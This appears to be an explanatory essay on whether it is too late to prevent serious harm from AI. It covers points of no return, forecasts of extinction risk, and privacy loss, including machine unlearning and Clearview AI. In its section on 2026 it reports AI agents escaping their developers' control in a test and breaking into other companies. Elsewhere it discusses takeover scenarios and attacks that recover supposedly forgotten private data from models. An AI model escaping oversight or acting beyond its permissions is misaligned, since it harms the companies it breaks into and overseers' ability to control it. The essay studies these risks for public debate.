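# Whether it is too late to prevent serious harm from AI, and whether extinction can still be avoided

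## The two claims about timing and the background to them

Two claims about timing often come up in arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that AI has already done serious damage to society and that more damage is now unavoidable. People have lost their privacy, governments have handed decisions about citizens to software, and companies have put products in front of millions before anyone knew what the products would do. The second claim is that people can still prevent the worst outcome, human extinction.

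A person can hold both claims without contradiction, because they concern different harms that come about in different ways and at different times. An extreme example dates from November 2023, when Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, asked experts how AI would affect daily life by 2040. One respondent wrote that "it is too late to stop it" and predicted billions of deaths from war, pandemics and a hotter climate, but still expected humans to survive. The forecast is consistent, though it comes with almost no argument. It is also weaker than the claim that extinction can still be avoided, since the respondent only expected survival and named nothing that anyone could do to make it more likely.

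### Harm done, locked-in harm and the worst cases

*Harm done* is harm that has already happened, whether or not anyone can repair it. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) gives a clear example. The Dutch tax authority used risk profiles created with AI to look for fraud, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families and demanded large sums back, which pushed them into poverty. *Locked-in harm* is harm still to come that no feasible measure begun now would prevent. Whether other families suffer the same next year depends on what tax authorities do in the meantime. Harm done, however extensive or well documented, is not by itself evidence that further harm is locked in.

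Two terms describe the worst cases. An *extinction-level outcome* is the death of all or nearly all humans. *Permanent disempowerment* means humans survive but lose control of their future for good. Surveys often count the two together, so a figure that looks like a probability of extinction may include futures in which billions of people are alive.

Most people who fear extinction from AI fear it from *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every intellectual task. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Some models have *open weights*, meaning the developer has published the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can copy and run it. This matters for timing because a developer can repair the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers but cannot recall copies that others have made. In the Harvard Gazette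 article *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper says he expects that a very large terrorist attack carried out with AI would probably involve either a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one. If he is right, open weights are one of the more plausible sources of locked-in harm.

### How things stand in December 2026

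Frontier models now work as agents, programs that use other software to carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic reported in April that its model Claude had completed an AI research experiment with minimal human input, according to SiliconANGLE, and both Anthropic and OpenAI use AI to automate some of their model development. Shahghasemi (2026) cites Google's figures for 2025, when 2 billion people a month saw the AI summaries in its search results and 650 million used its Gemini app. Public alarm grew out of break-ins by AI agents over the summer. In late July OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a technology company. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies too, four in Anthropic's case and one in Meta's. By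 October, Pazzanese was writing of hundreds of breached corporate and government systems. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said, as TheWrap reported, that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* ran the headline that the resignation had propelled AI risk "into the Public Eye".

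Concern about AI ending humanity has risen among American liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals are now concerned, up from 42% in 2023, compared with 44% of conservatives, who were at 45% in 2023. The comparison spans three years, so it cannot isolate the effect of one resignation or one summer of hacks.

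### Those who say the chance has gone

Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the term "surveillance capitalism" for the business of collecting personal data to predict and steer behaviour, made one of the bluntest versions of the claim about damage in January 2023, under the Irish Times headline *‘Privacy has been extinguished. It is now a zombie’* (2023). In Harvard Magazine's *Ending Surveillance Capitalism* (2024), Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, maintains that "it's not too late" to stop the exploitation of personal data, though only if the whole system of law and enforcement responds. Both accept that companies have taken the data, but they disagree about whether this has to continue.

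More recently, Mel Sellick wrote in a collection of expert essays that Imagining the Digital Future published in March 2026: "AI has fundamentally changed the relational fabric of our society. Full stop." Sellick means people's relations to themselves, their work and their knowledge as well as to each other, and is claiming that harm, or at least change, has already happened. In the same collection, Fernando Barrio describes AI as infrastructure through which institutions "perceive reality and act upon it", more consequential and less visible than a year earlier. If Barrio is right, some of the change will be hard to undo, because people seldom remove infrastructure they no longer notice.

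Critics also point to technologies that societies failed to stop in time. The environmental writer Richard Heinberg made this comparison in Resilience's *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2024), which the site republished in October 2026, a few months after his death. He argued that Americans could have limited the spread of the car in the early twentieth century by improving public transport, and so avoided more than 40,000 road deaths a year. He thought they might also have prevented the atomic bomb, and that precautionary rules could have kept toxic chemicals from spreading over the planet, but people let each opportunity pass. On AI, he wrote that "now we have one more chance", and he wanted a global treaty to ban the technology outright, though he was unsure whether the opportunity still existed. Some readers who commented on the essay were more fatalistic. One feared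 that AI could no longer be contained, and another predicted that a ban "can't, and it won't" happen.

Social media is the favourite example of a missed chance, and the people who cite it come closest to holding both claims at once. Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, said in a November 2025 interview (transcript in The Singju Post) that he and his colleagues used to call the AI behind social media humanity's "first contact" with a narrow, misaligned AI, meaning one that pursued something other than what people wanted. His co-founder Aza Raskin draws on the same history in Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win* and argues that it is not too late to change course on AI. The *Past President's Column* in The Amplifier, a psychologists' newsletter, makes the point by comparison with a house under construction. It says that by the time the US Surgeon General issued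 an advisory on social media and young people's mental health, in 2023, psychologists were trying to fit safeguards to something already built into a generation's lives. "We were only late," it says, but it adds that the blueprints for AI are still on the table.

All three treat the damage from social media as a warning about AI. None of them shows that it is too late to prevent comparable damage from today's chatbots, which the full claim about damage requires.

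### Those who say a short time remains

Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before that. In October 2026, he wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving 2026) that the odds of superintelligent AI killing everyone are about even, and that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide whether it happens. He wants a pause in AI development now because he does not expect the basic disagreements about AI's future and safety to be settled until it is too late to change course, so he sees waiting for agreement as choosing not to act.

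Others also think time is running out but differ on what to do. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with him, proposed a plan to slow AI development without stopping it. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen says development under the plan would take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of the one year it might take on the present course, and Kokotajlo explains that a delay gives society time to prepare and to solve problems. A guest commentary that RUSI, a British defence think tank, published in June 2026 goes further. It calls on the United Kingdom to prohibit the development of superintelligence domestically and then build a coalition of states for a global prohibition. The proposal relies on the idea that no state gains from a technology nobody can control. That may be true, but it will not persuade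 states that think superintelligence might be controllable.

Someone can also think it is too late for one measure but not for another. *iMessage from Claude Mythos* (2026), a newspaper column by Nishant Shah reposted by QOSHE, claims in its headline that it is too late for regulation but that AI needs slowing down. A claim that it is "too late" therefore needs to specify the measure and its point of no return, the date after which that measure no longer helps much.

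The answer in Pazzanese's article to its title question is no, provided AI companies act decisively. That answer rests on a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, co-authored by Casper, about a first major terrorist attack carried out with AI. The paper defines a major attack as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. An attack on that scale would be terrible but nowhere near an extinction-level outcome, so the finding is little evidence about whether superintelligence can be kept under control.

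### Those who think extinction is the wrong subject

A third group would rather drop the question of extinction, or at least give it lower priority. The journalist Branko Marcetic wrote Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) at the height of the September debate, which he considered largely beside the point. He does not tell readers to ignore superintelligence, but he argues that AI already does immense harm because it is error-ridden and institutions push it into everything anyway. He cites students who use AI to do their thinking as well as their assignments, and a case from the spring of 2026, reported by CNN, in which a US military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo and the chatbot invented components of a nuclear weapons programme. American planes had taken off for an operation to board the ship before officials found the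 mistake. Marcetic adds that a war between the United States and China could well turn nuclear. His example weakens the division between present harms and threats to survival, since on his own account an unreliable chatbot can contribute to both.

Cory Doctorow, the writer and digital-rights activist, disagrees both with people who think social damage is unavoidable and with people who fear extinction, because both groups assume a bad outcome is inevitable. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), he argues that AI dominance is not a foregone conclusion and discusses how to burst the investment bubble.

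The most careful version of the case for present harms is an older one, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* by Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023). It answered a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI researchers and executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan reasoned that most signatories must think runaway AI was some way off and depended on a scientific advance nobody could foresee. If so, harms that are already here, and that people can already reduce, should come first. They also thought that humans misusing AI would cause any given harm well before a rogue AI did. The argument about urgency is weaker now, since Irving thinks the decisive years have already begun and could be over in two years, and Coxon speaks of the end of the decade. The argument about misuse has held up better, and the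 American public seems to share it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, found that 73% of respondents are concerned about a threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, notes that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others.

### Why lateness is so hard to judge

In 1980 David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, described a double bind now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is young, people could change it cheaply, but they cannot yet tell what it will do (a problem of information). Once its effects are plain, firms, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive (a problem of power).

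Social media fits the pattern well, but superintelligence fits it oddly because it has both of Collingridge's problems at once, while he placed them at different times. Its effects are still unknown, as they would be for a young technology, but the companies and investments that a government would have to restrain are already enormous, as they would be for an old one. Collingridge recommended trial and error, which means taking small steps, keeping designs flexible and limiting the harm from mistakes so that people can learn from them. A school system can treat chatbots this way, but the approach fails for extinction because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

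Two related ideas explain why change is so hard at the late stage. *Path dependence* means that earlier choices narrow later ones. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that once market dominance, infrastructure or institutional routine has set AI's course, reversing it becomes difficult or impossible, so the timing of a rule matters as much as its content. Paz bases this on the theory of complex systems and leaves open whether reversal is only difficult or actually impossible, which someone judging whether it is too late would want to know.

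The historian Thomas Hughes used the term *technological momentum* for a shift in influence over time. A society shapes a young technology fairly freely, but as the technology grows and becomes part of daily life, it increasingly shapes the society. American cities that grew up after the car look different from older ones and would be hard to rebuild. But momentum is a matter of degree. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 helped turn the American public against nuclear power, even though it was already a large industry.

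The two claims are logically compatible, but evidence for one can bear on the other. Brauner and Chan trace present harms and the risk of extinction to the same causes: nobody knows how to build AI systems that reliably do what their makers intend, and competition rewards companies that release AI systems anyway, with little accountability. If those pressures made the social damage unavoidable, they are also still adding to the risk of extinction. Lazar and colleagues made a similar point from the other side of the debate when they asked why anyone should trust society to manage future AI if it will not deal with the AI it has.

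Visible damage can also lead people to slow a technology down, as it did with nuclear power. After the summer's breaches, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged a slowdown, and OpenAI announced a pause in training its most advanced models. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans favour slowing AI development but not stopping it.

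## Stating a claim of lateness so that it can be checked

DitchAI's *The clock is running* is a campaign web page that counts down to a "point of no return", when AI systems get beyond "recoverable human oversight". DitchAI blames AI agents that act without anyone's approval, models that nobody really understands and the lack of any international agreement. But it names nothing that people could do before the countdown ends and could no longer do afterwards, so nobody could tell after the clock reached zero whether the countdown had been right.

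"It is too late to prevent serious harm from AI" is neither true nor false until the speaker specifies five things: which harm and how severe, which measures, who would take them, what they would have to give up, and by what date. Changing any one of these can turn a true claim into a false one.

The answer can change several times over depending on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports on a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of human extinction at 6%. Among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, the medians were 9% and 1%. These figures illustrate the effect of severity, but they are no guide to the danger from AI today, because they are four years old and also cover nuclear weapons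 and biological risks.

Researchers who want to compare forecasts sometimes define "existential catastrophe" in unusual detail. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Jhrosenberg describes a study that counted two outcomes: extinction, and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The study defined such a collapse as either a world economy below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or a population below 1 million, beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years. No forecaster today can check whether a collapse lasts that long, but two forecasters who use this definition at least know that they disagree about the same thing.

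*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) discusses whether to define such a catastrophe by what eventually happens or by humanity's prospects at the time, for example by a loss of potential. If it is defined by lost potential, the catastrophe could occur on the day people lose the power to prevent a disaster, while everyone is still alive. The harm and the loss of the chance to prevent it would then be the same event, so nobody could ask how long before the harm the chance was lost. It is therefore better to judge lateness against a physical event, such as the death of nearly all humans, and to treat the loss of the chance to prevent it separately.

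The measure and who would take it matter just as much. Once others have copied a model's open weights, it is too late for the developer to recall it, but perhaps not too late for someone else to take a different measure. People most often fail to say what would have to be sacrificed. A government that closed every data centre in its territory would prevent much harm from AI, but would also shut down much of its banking system. People who say "nothing can be done" nearly always mean that nothing can be done without a greater sacrifice than they would accept, and they ought to say how much they would accept.

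### Why the last chance can come years before the disaster

A claim that it is too late should be dated to when the harm can no longer be prevented, which can come before the harm itself. Kokotajlo (2020) made this point in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a short essay on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI risk. He called this date the point of no return and defined it as "the day we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk". He was thinking partly of careers. Someone who expects AI to take over in fifteen years might feel safe spending six of them on a doctorate, but should ask when it will become too late to help.

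He gave three scenarios in which that day comes long before any AI holds political power. In one, a company has built an AI agent that outperforms humans and still keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue what people want), and rivals will soon have their own version. There is no time to convince the rivals of the danger, so they will release theirs. The outcome is already settled, even though the AI's conquest may take years.

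In another scenario, many weak and narrow AIs, rather than a single powerful system, spread through the economy. Their abilities improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and so much money depends on them that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down. People then wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker. Of the three scenarios, this one is the easiest to compare with the present, which matches it only partly. A lot of money already depends on AI, but in the autumn of 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies themselves urged a slowdown, and most Americans wanted one.

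In the remaining scenario, AI is still not very capable except at persuasion, and ideological factions with more money and data have used it so thoroughly that governments and AI projects can no longer take a new danger seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the community of people worried about AI might break up or get worse at seeking the truth. American concern about AI ending humanity has split along ideological lines since 2023, which is the kind of division he feared, but there is no sign that AI persuasion caused it. It is also hard to say how much politicisation would be enough to prevent a response, since societies have dealt with some dangers while bitterly divided.

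The philosopher Toby Ord, whom he quotes, had made a similar point about existential risks in general, saying that people should focus on "the time when you can do something about it" rather than the time of the event. Ord's example is climate change, because its effects arrive long after their causes.

Near the end of the essay, Kokotajlo adds, too briefly, that influence over the future might decline over several years rather than vanish in a day, and that the decline may have begun years ago. If so, no single day marks the point at which it becomes too late, and "too late" depends on how much loss of influence someone chooses as the threshold.

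### The ball and the net

A critic in the discussion under Kokotajlo's essay thought the idea of a point of no return was underspecified. The critic's example is a 1-kilogram ball dropped from a height. Nobody can say when it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground without first saying how they would stop it. They might use a net that holds only if the ball's momentum stays below some limit. The ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second, so a net with a limit of 49 units stops working after five seconds, and one twice as strong works for ten. (The critic calls the limit a force, but the calculation works only if it is momentum.) Because the point of no return depends on the net, it would be strange to determine that point first and then use it to decide how strong a net to buy.

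Someone who says that the point of no return for AI is in 2028 is assuming a particular safeguard, perhaps voluntary commitments by companies or a treaty with inspectors. People who disagree about the date may agree about AI but have different safeguards in mind.

Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He replied that he had never considered the point an objective fact about the world, and that the essay had defined it relative to a "we", a group of people who have some influence now that could shrink drastically. This specifies the actor but not the measure or the cost. The "we" is also small. A few hundred researchers and campaigners could lose all their influence on AI companies while the United States government still had plenty.

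The critic still doubted that any identifiable point exists, even after the assumptions are spelled out, because real influence is too complicated to trace everything that went wrong to one event. The critic argued that a pessimist should think most of the chance is already in the past, and could blame the founding of OpenAI, the mathematician Norbert Wiener for not abandoning his other work in 1960 to work on alignment, or the ancient Greeks for failing to discover natural selection. Another commenter suggested 1837, because Charles Babbage could have kept his design for an early mechanical computer to himself. A third participant described the opposite extreme, in which "could" covers anything physically possible and it is never too late, since somebody could always type out the code of a safe AI by luck.

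The date after which it is too late could fall anywhere from 1837 to never, and only restricting the claim to feasible measures narrows that range. A measure is feasible if people know how to carry it out, somebody is in a position to take it, and it costs no more than a stated amount.

Kokotajlo also replied to the argument about the past, saying he had meant to measure the loss of influence against the influence people have now. Even if they had far more five years ago, the point of no return comes when they have lost most of what little remains. This is sensible for someone planning a career, since nobody can now use the influence they had in 2015. But his definition can't be used to check whether it is *already* too late, because the baseline moves with the present and so the answer is always no. Testing that claim requires a fixed threshold.

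Influence may grow as well as shrink. One commenter on the essay wrote that people today are trying to shape outcomes they cannot see, and that tomorrow they will know more and be able to do more. Collingridge's dilemma contains the same two tendencies. A measure nobody has invented yet could become possible later, so the point of no return for today's measures may come before the last chance overall.

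### When people could switch AI off but will not

Gabriel Alfour's 2025 post *AI Timelines and Points of no return* distinguishes two points of no return. The *hard* point comes when AI systems are capable enough to stop humanity from turning them off. The *soft* point comes when people could still turn them off but will not want to, because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the armed forces, relations between states or even people's love lives. Alfour thinks the soft point gets too little attention, is roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one, and will probably come first.

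He also thinks some chances have already passed. He writes that a single G20 country could once conceivably have made a ban on superintelligence its own priority, or a Western country could have decided to take on the big technology companies and lead the others. He now finds such leadership almost inconceivable. A commenter disagreed, arguing that China's leader could decide that superintelligence has to be stopped and put the whole state behind the effort, or that voters who had lost their jobs to AI could elect a government that would act.

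The same commenter made the more basic objection that political will may be absent now, appear in a few years and then disappear again, and asked how its absence could then be a point of no return. Alfour conceded that he had put this badly. He had meant a situation in which everything is "so captive" that no independent will to govern is left.

That idea is coherent, but it describes a much rarer and more extreme situation than a public that doesn't want to give up its chatbots, so there is less reason to think it is close. One test is to ask what would happen if the people in charge changed their minds tomorrow. If a government could pass a law and companies would obey it, only the will is missing. If ministries could no longer work without the companies they were trying to restrain, or if officials depended on AI systems for every judgement about AI, Alfour's description might fit. Whether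 any country is near that state depends on its institutions, so opinion polls alone can't settle it.

### How much could still be prevented

Most of these disputes are about quantities, and a little arithmetic keeps them apart. Call the probability of the harm under *business as usual* P0. Business as usual means that companies and governments keep to present practice and add no new safeguards. Call the *remaining risk* P1: the probability of the harm if people take the best feasible measures, starting on a given date. The *preventable share* is the fraction of the original risk that those measures would remove:

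preventable share = (P0 − P1) / P0

If a harm has a probability of 50% and the best measures would lower it to 40%, the preventable share is 10/50, or a fifth. The remaining risk is dreadful, but much can still be done, because the measures cut the probability by ten percentage points. If another harm has a probability of 5% and the best measures would lower it to 4.9%, the preventable share is 0.1/5, or 2%. That harm will probably never happen, and even the best measures would barely change its probability. A pessimist and an optimist could each call either case "too late" or "not too late" without saying anything false.

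"The damage is locked in" means that P1 is close to 100%, and "nothing can be done" means that the share is close to zero. The first claim implies the second. Since P0 cannot exceed 100%, the share cannot exceed 1 − P1, so if the remaining risk is 95%, the best measures can remove at most a twentieth of the danger. But a small share does not imply that the harm is likely, as the 5% case shows.

The claim that extinction "can still be avoided" has the same ambiguity. It may mean that humans will probably survive (P1 is low) or that people can make survival more likely (the share is substantial).

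Published estimates of extinction risk are usually neither P0 nor P1. When forecasters are asked for the probability of a disaster, they tend to allow for the chance that people will do something about it. If q is the probability that people take the measures, the overall figure is

P = q × P1 + (1 − q) × P0

Suppose one researcher thinks the risk is 50% without new measures and 10% with them, and that the measures have a one in four chance of being adopted. Her overall estimate is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%. A colleague who thinks the risk is 40% whatever anyone does would give the same answer in a survey, even though he thinks none of the risk is preventable and she thinks the measures would prevent four-fifths of it. Irving's estimate of even odds likewise doesn't show how much he thinks a pause would help, though his argument for a pause makes it clear that he thinks it would help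 a lot.

Political will mostly affects q. When governments are unwilling to act, the measures are less likely to be taken, but the share they would remove if taken stays the same. The measures would stop being feasible, and the share would fall, only if the unwillingness were permanent, as in Alfour's captive state.

The formula also sets a fixed threshold for the point of no return. Suppose the best measures would remove 60% of a risk if they began in 2027, 30% in 2029 and 5% in 2031. Someone who thinks action is worthwhile only if it removes at least half the risk will put the point of no return between 2027 and 2029, while someone who requires only a tenth will put it between 2029 and 2031. Since they agree on the facts, they should argue about the threshold.

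Probability is a poor measure of the many social harms that are matters of degree. AI will certainly reduce some people's privacy, so P0 and P1 are both 100% and the share is zero, which makes the situation look hopeless when it may not be. Setting a level of severity or counting cases avoids this problem. If a fraud-detection system would wrongly accuse 20,000 families over five years, and independent checks would reduce that to 5,000, the checks would prevent three-quarters of the harm.

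### A checklist, and one claim rewritten

Anyone making or checking a claim of lateness can ask for five things:

1. Which harm, and how severe? The answer should be an event or a quantity that an outsider could recognise, and it should keep extinction apart from permanent disempowerment.
2. Which measures? "Regulation" is too broad, while a ban on training models above a stated size is specific enough.
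3. Who would take them? A measure may be out of reach for one company or country and still open to a group of them.
4. At what cost? This includes money, lost benefits and lost freedoms.
5. By what date? There are two dates to give, one for when the measures begin and one for when the harm would have happened.

With those settled, the speaker can put rough numbers on P0 and P1.

Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* contains a good sentence to practise on: "Societal transformations are baked into existing technical capabilities". The sentence doesn't specify a transformation, a measure that would fail to stop it, or a date. The think tank also says that today's AI "can" alter jobs and cultural life once enough people use it, which is much weaker than "baked in". It adds that there is no business-as-usual scenario, by which it seems to mean that society will not carry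 on much as before, though the formula uses that phrase differently.

Someone could make a checkable claim of lateness by predicting, with 95% probability, that clerical employment in the European Union will be at least 30% below its 2026 level by the end of 2031. They would add that the probability would still be 90% if AI companies released no model more capable than today's from July 2027 and EU governments spent up to 1% of national income a year on keeping clerical workers in their jobs.

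The numbers are made up, and the Centre may have had something different in mind. But an economist could now dispute the claim, for instance by checking whether firms that adopted current models early cut clerical staff or gave them other work. The preventable share is 5/95, or about 5%, so someone who thinks wage subsidies work better than that can present evidence.

The outcome in 2031 would test only part of the claim. If governments did nothing and clerical employment barely fell, the 95% would look badly wrong. If it fell by 40% instead, the 95% would look reasonable, but nobody would know whether the subsidies could have saved the jobs.

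## Checking whether lost privacy can be recovered

The claim that "privacy is gone" is as hard to check as the claim that "societal transformations are baked in". A leaked password and a leaked genome are both losses of privacy, but a person can change only the password. Whether it is too late therefore depends on the kind of data. A loss is *repairable* if the person can roughly return to their situation before it. It is *containable* if they can't regain control of the data but people can still limit how others use it, and *permanent* if neither is feasible.

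### The case that the loss is permanent

There is a good argument for pessimism that doesn't rely on the many past announcements that privacy was dead. Data cost almost nothing to copy, so by the time someone asks one company to delete a record, others may have copies, and nobody keeps a list of who does. Some records describe things people cannot change, such as their faces and genomes. People who never shared their data are also exposed, because their relatives and friends shared theirs. Companies have also trained AI models on personal data, and a model can retain details after the company has erased the original files.

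All of this is true to some degree, but the step about copying is weaker than it seems, because the harm comes from whoever uses a copy, and many of the likeliest users answer to a regulator. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, lets people demand that an organisation erase their data. The EDPB (2026), the board on which the EU's data protection authorities sit, asked 764 organisations how they handle such demands and found seven recurring problems. Some organisations had no proper procedure, and some used weak anonymisation as a substitute for deletion. *Delete and Disclose*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, reports that the board also found many organisations following good practices, such as having a dedicated team for these requests. Organisations are unlikely to make themselves look worse to a regulator than they are, so actual practice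 is probably somewhat worse than these findings suggest.

The step about faces needs a correction, because faces were never secret. People have lost the anonymity of being a stranger in public, but only where somebody runs a search engine that connects faces to names. People can regulate such a search engine even though they cannot change their faces.

Genomes are a better example for the pessimists because they also support the claim that one person's data can expose relatives. In 2018, Erlich, Shor, Pe'er and Carmi estimated in *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* that searching a database of 1.28 million people would turn up a third cousin or closer relative for about 60% of Americans of European descent. Investigators can often identify the person from such a match. When hackers broke into about 14,000 accounts at the testing company 23andMe in 2023,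 they reached data on about 6.9 million people, because the site let customers see information about their genetic relatives.

Still, someone has to permit the search. In 2019 the genealogy site GEDmatch changed its rules so that police could search only the profiles of users who had agreed to it, and police immediately lost access to about a million profiles. A Florida judge soon signed a warrant that let a detective search the whole database anyway. Access to even genetic data can therefore be restricted, but a single warrant can override the restriction.

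### Why a model cannot simply delete a person

An engineer can find a person's record in a database, but not in a trained model. Training slightly adjusts a very large number of parameters for each example, so no parameter belongs to any one person. *Machine unlearning* is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model. The strictest standard, which *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) traces to Cao and Yang, requires the resulting model to be statistically identical to one trained from scratch without those data.

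The obvious way to meet that standard is to retrain the model. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models, and that thousands of people might each ask for it. A company can save money by handling requests in batches, or by organising training so that only part of it needs repeating. Most practical methods for language models instead adjust the finished model until it stops giving the unwanted answer. Bogen and colleagues distinguish *removal*, which concerns what shaped the parameters, from *suppression*, which concerns what the model outputs, and neither guarantees the other. Lawyers have not settled whether the GDPR's right to erasure extends to trained models.

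Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether private facts can be recovered from a model after common unlearning methods are applied. They invented 400 people, gave each a birth year, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number, and trained a model until it could recite all of these details. Then they applied five unlearning methods to some of the facts and tried to recover those facts.

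One method made the model answer questions about the chosen postcodes with nonsense, which earned a perfect score for forgetting. But a language model ranks every possible next character by likelihood, and the method had worked by pushing the right characters down the ranking. The researchers therefore recovered about 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes by considering only the letters and digits that could occur in a postcode and picking the *least* likely one each time. Another method taught the model to reply that it didn't know. Its forgetting score for birth years fell from 82% to 3% once the researchers restricted the answers to plausible digits. A third method resisted these tricks better, but the model had forgotten less to begin with.

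The postcode figure comes from only five invented people, so the exact percentage is unreliable. The comparison with retraining matters more, because the same attack did no better than chance on a model that had never been trained on the facts. The attack was therefore finding real traces when it succeeded.

Forgetting can also depend on the language of the question. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) compared seven methods on a standard English test, and only their own passed. After they used it to remove facts in English, the model also passed in Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi script. However, removing the part of the model's knowledge that the languages share made it forget in all of them. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) similarly finds that a good score on tests that use only straightforward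 questions doesn't rule out someone recovering the information with a cleverly worded one.

Most of this evidence concerns invented facts that researchers added to a model late in training. Real personal details, absorbed earlier from the web, may behave differently. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test built from real-world knowledge for models that handle images. On this test, unlearning a concept often failed to carry over to examples that weren't used to erase it. This result gives little reason to hope that testing on invented facts made unlearning methods look worse than they are.

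Even perfect deletion can expose someone's private information. Suppose a website publishes the average monthly salary of four colleagues, which is 3,000 euros. One asks for deletion, and the average drops to 2,800. Anyone who saw both figures can work out that the person who left earns 3,600. If two more then withdraw, the published average is the remaining colleague's salary. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves a much stronger result of this kind. For some tasks, an attacker who controls a few participants can reconstruct nearly all the training data, even if the system retrains perfectly after each deletion.

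How much this matters depends on who holds the model. The attack by Hu and colleagues requires access to the model's internal likelihoods, which outsiders normally lack when the developer runs the model on its own computers. Anyone can try it on a model with open weights. But models memorise only a portion of their training data, so most people whose names appear in it have probably lost little privacy through the model itself. Developers also replace their models often, and leaving someone's data out of the next training run is much easier than removing it from a model that has already been trained.

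### Orders to delete the whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has avoided the difficulty by ordering companies to destroy models. In January 2021 it announced a settlement with Everalbum, which had kept photos from closed accounts after promising to delete them and had used customers' photos to develop face recognition. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had built with them. A March 2022 settlement imposed a similar requirement on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' consent. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid also had to delete its images and the algorithms derived from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

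These orders count against the claim that nobody can remove data from AI after training. But they concerned models for narrow products, which a company can survive losing. Destroying a frontier model because it contains some unlawfully obtained records would be a far greater loss, and regulators would have to decide how many people must have been wronged to justify it.

### Clearview AI and the limits of a fine

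The American company Clearview AI is the hardest case for anyone who thinks the law can take data back. It copies photographs from public websites and converts each face into a *template*, a set of numbers that describes its geometry. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared. Judge Hamilton of a US federal appeals court notes in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026) that the results can reveal a person's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name.

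Clearview's database held 3 billion images in March 2020, according to Fortune (2020). IAPP's *Clearview AI tells investors it could have 100B facial images* (2022) reports more than 10 billion in February 2022, with 1.5 billion added each month and a target of 100 billion within a year. The total passed 40 billion by November 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI tops 40 billion reference images in facial recognition database*, and 50 billion by June 2024. TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* (2025) puts it above 60 billion in October 2025, and Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now lists more than 70 billion. The database is still short of 100 billion years after the target date, and growth may have slowed, since going from 40 to 50 billion took seven months and going from 50 to 60 billion took about sixteen. But these are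 the company's own rounded figures, and many of the newer images must show people who were already in the database.

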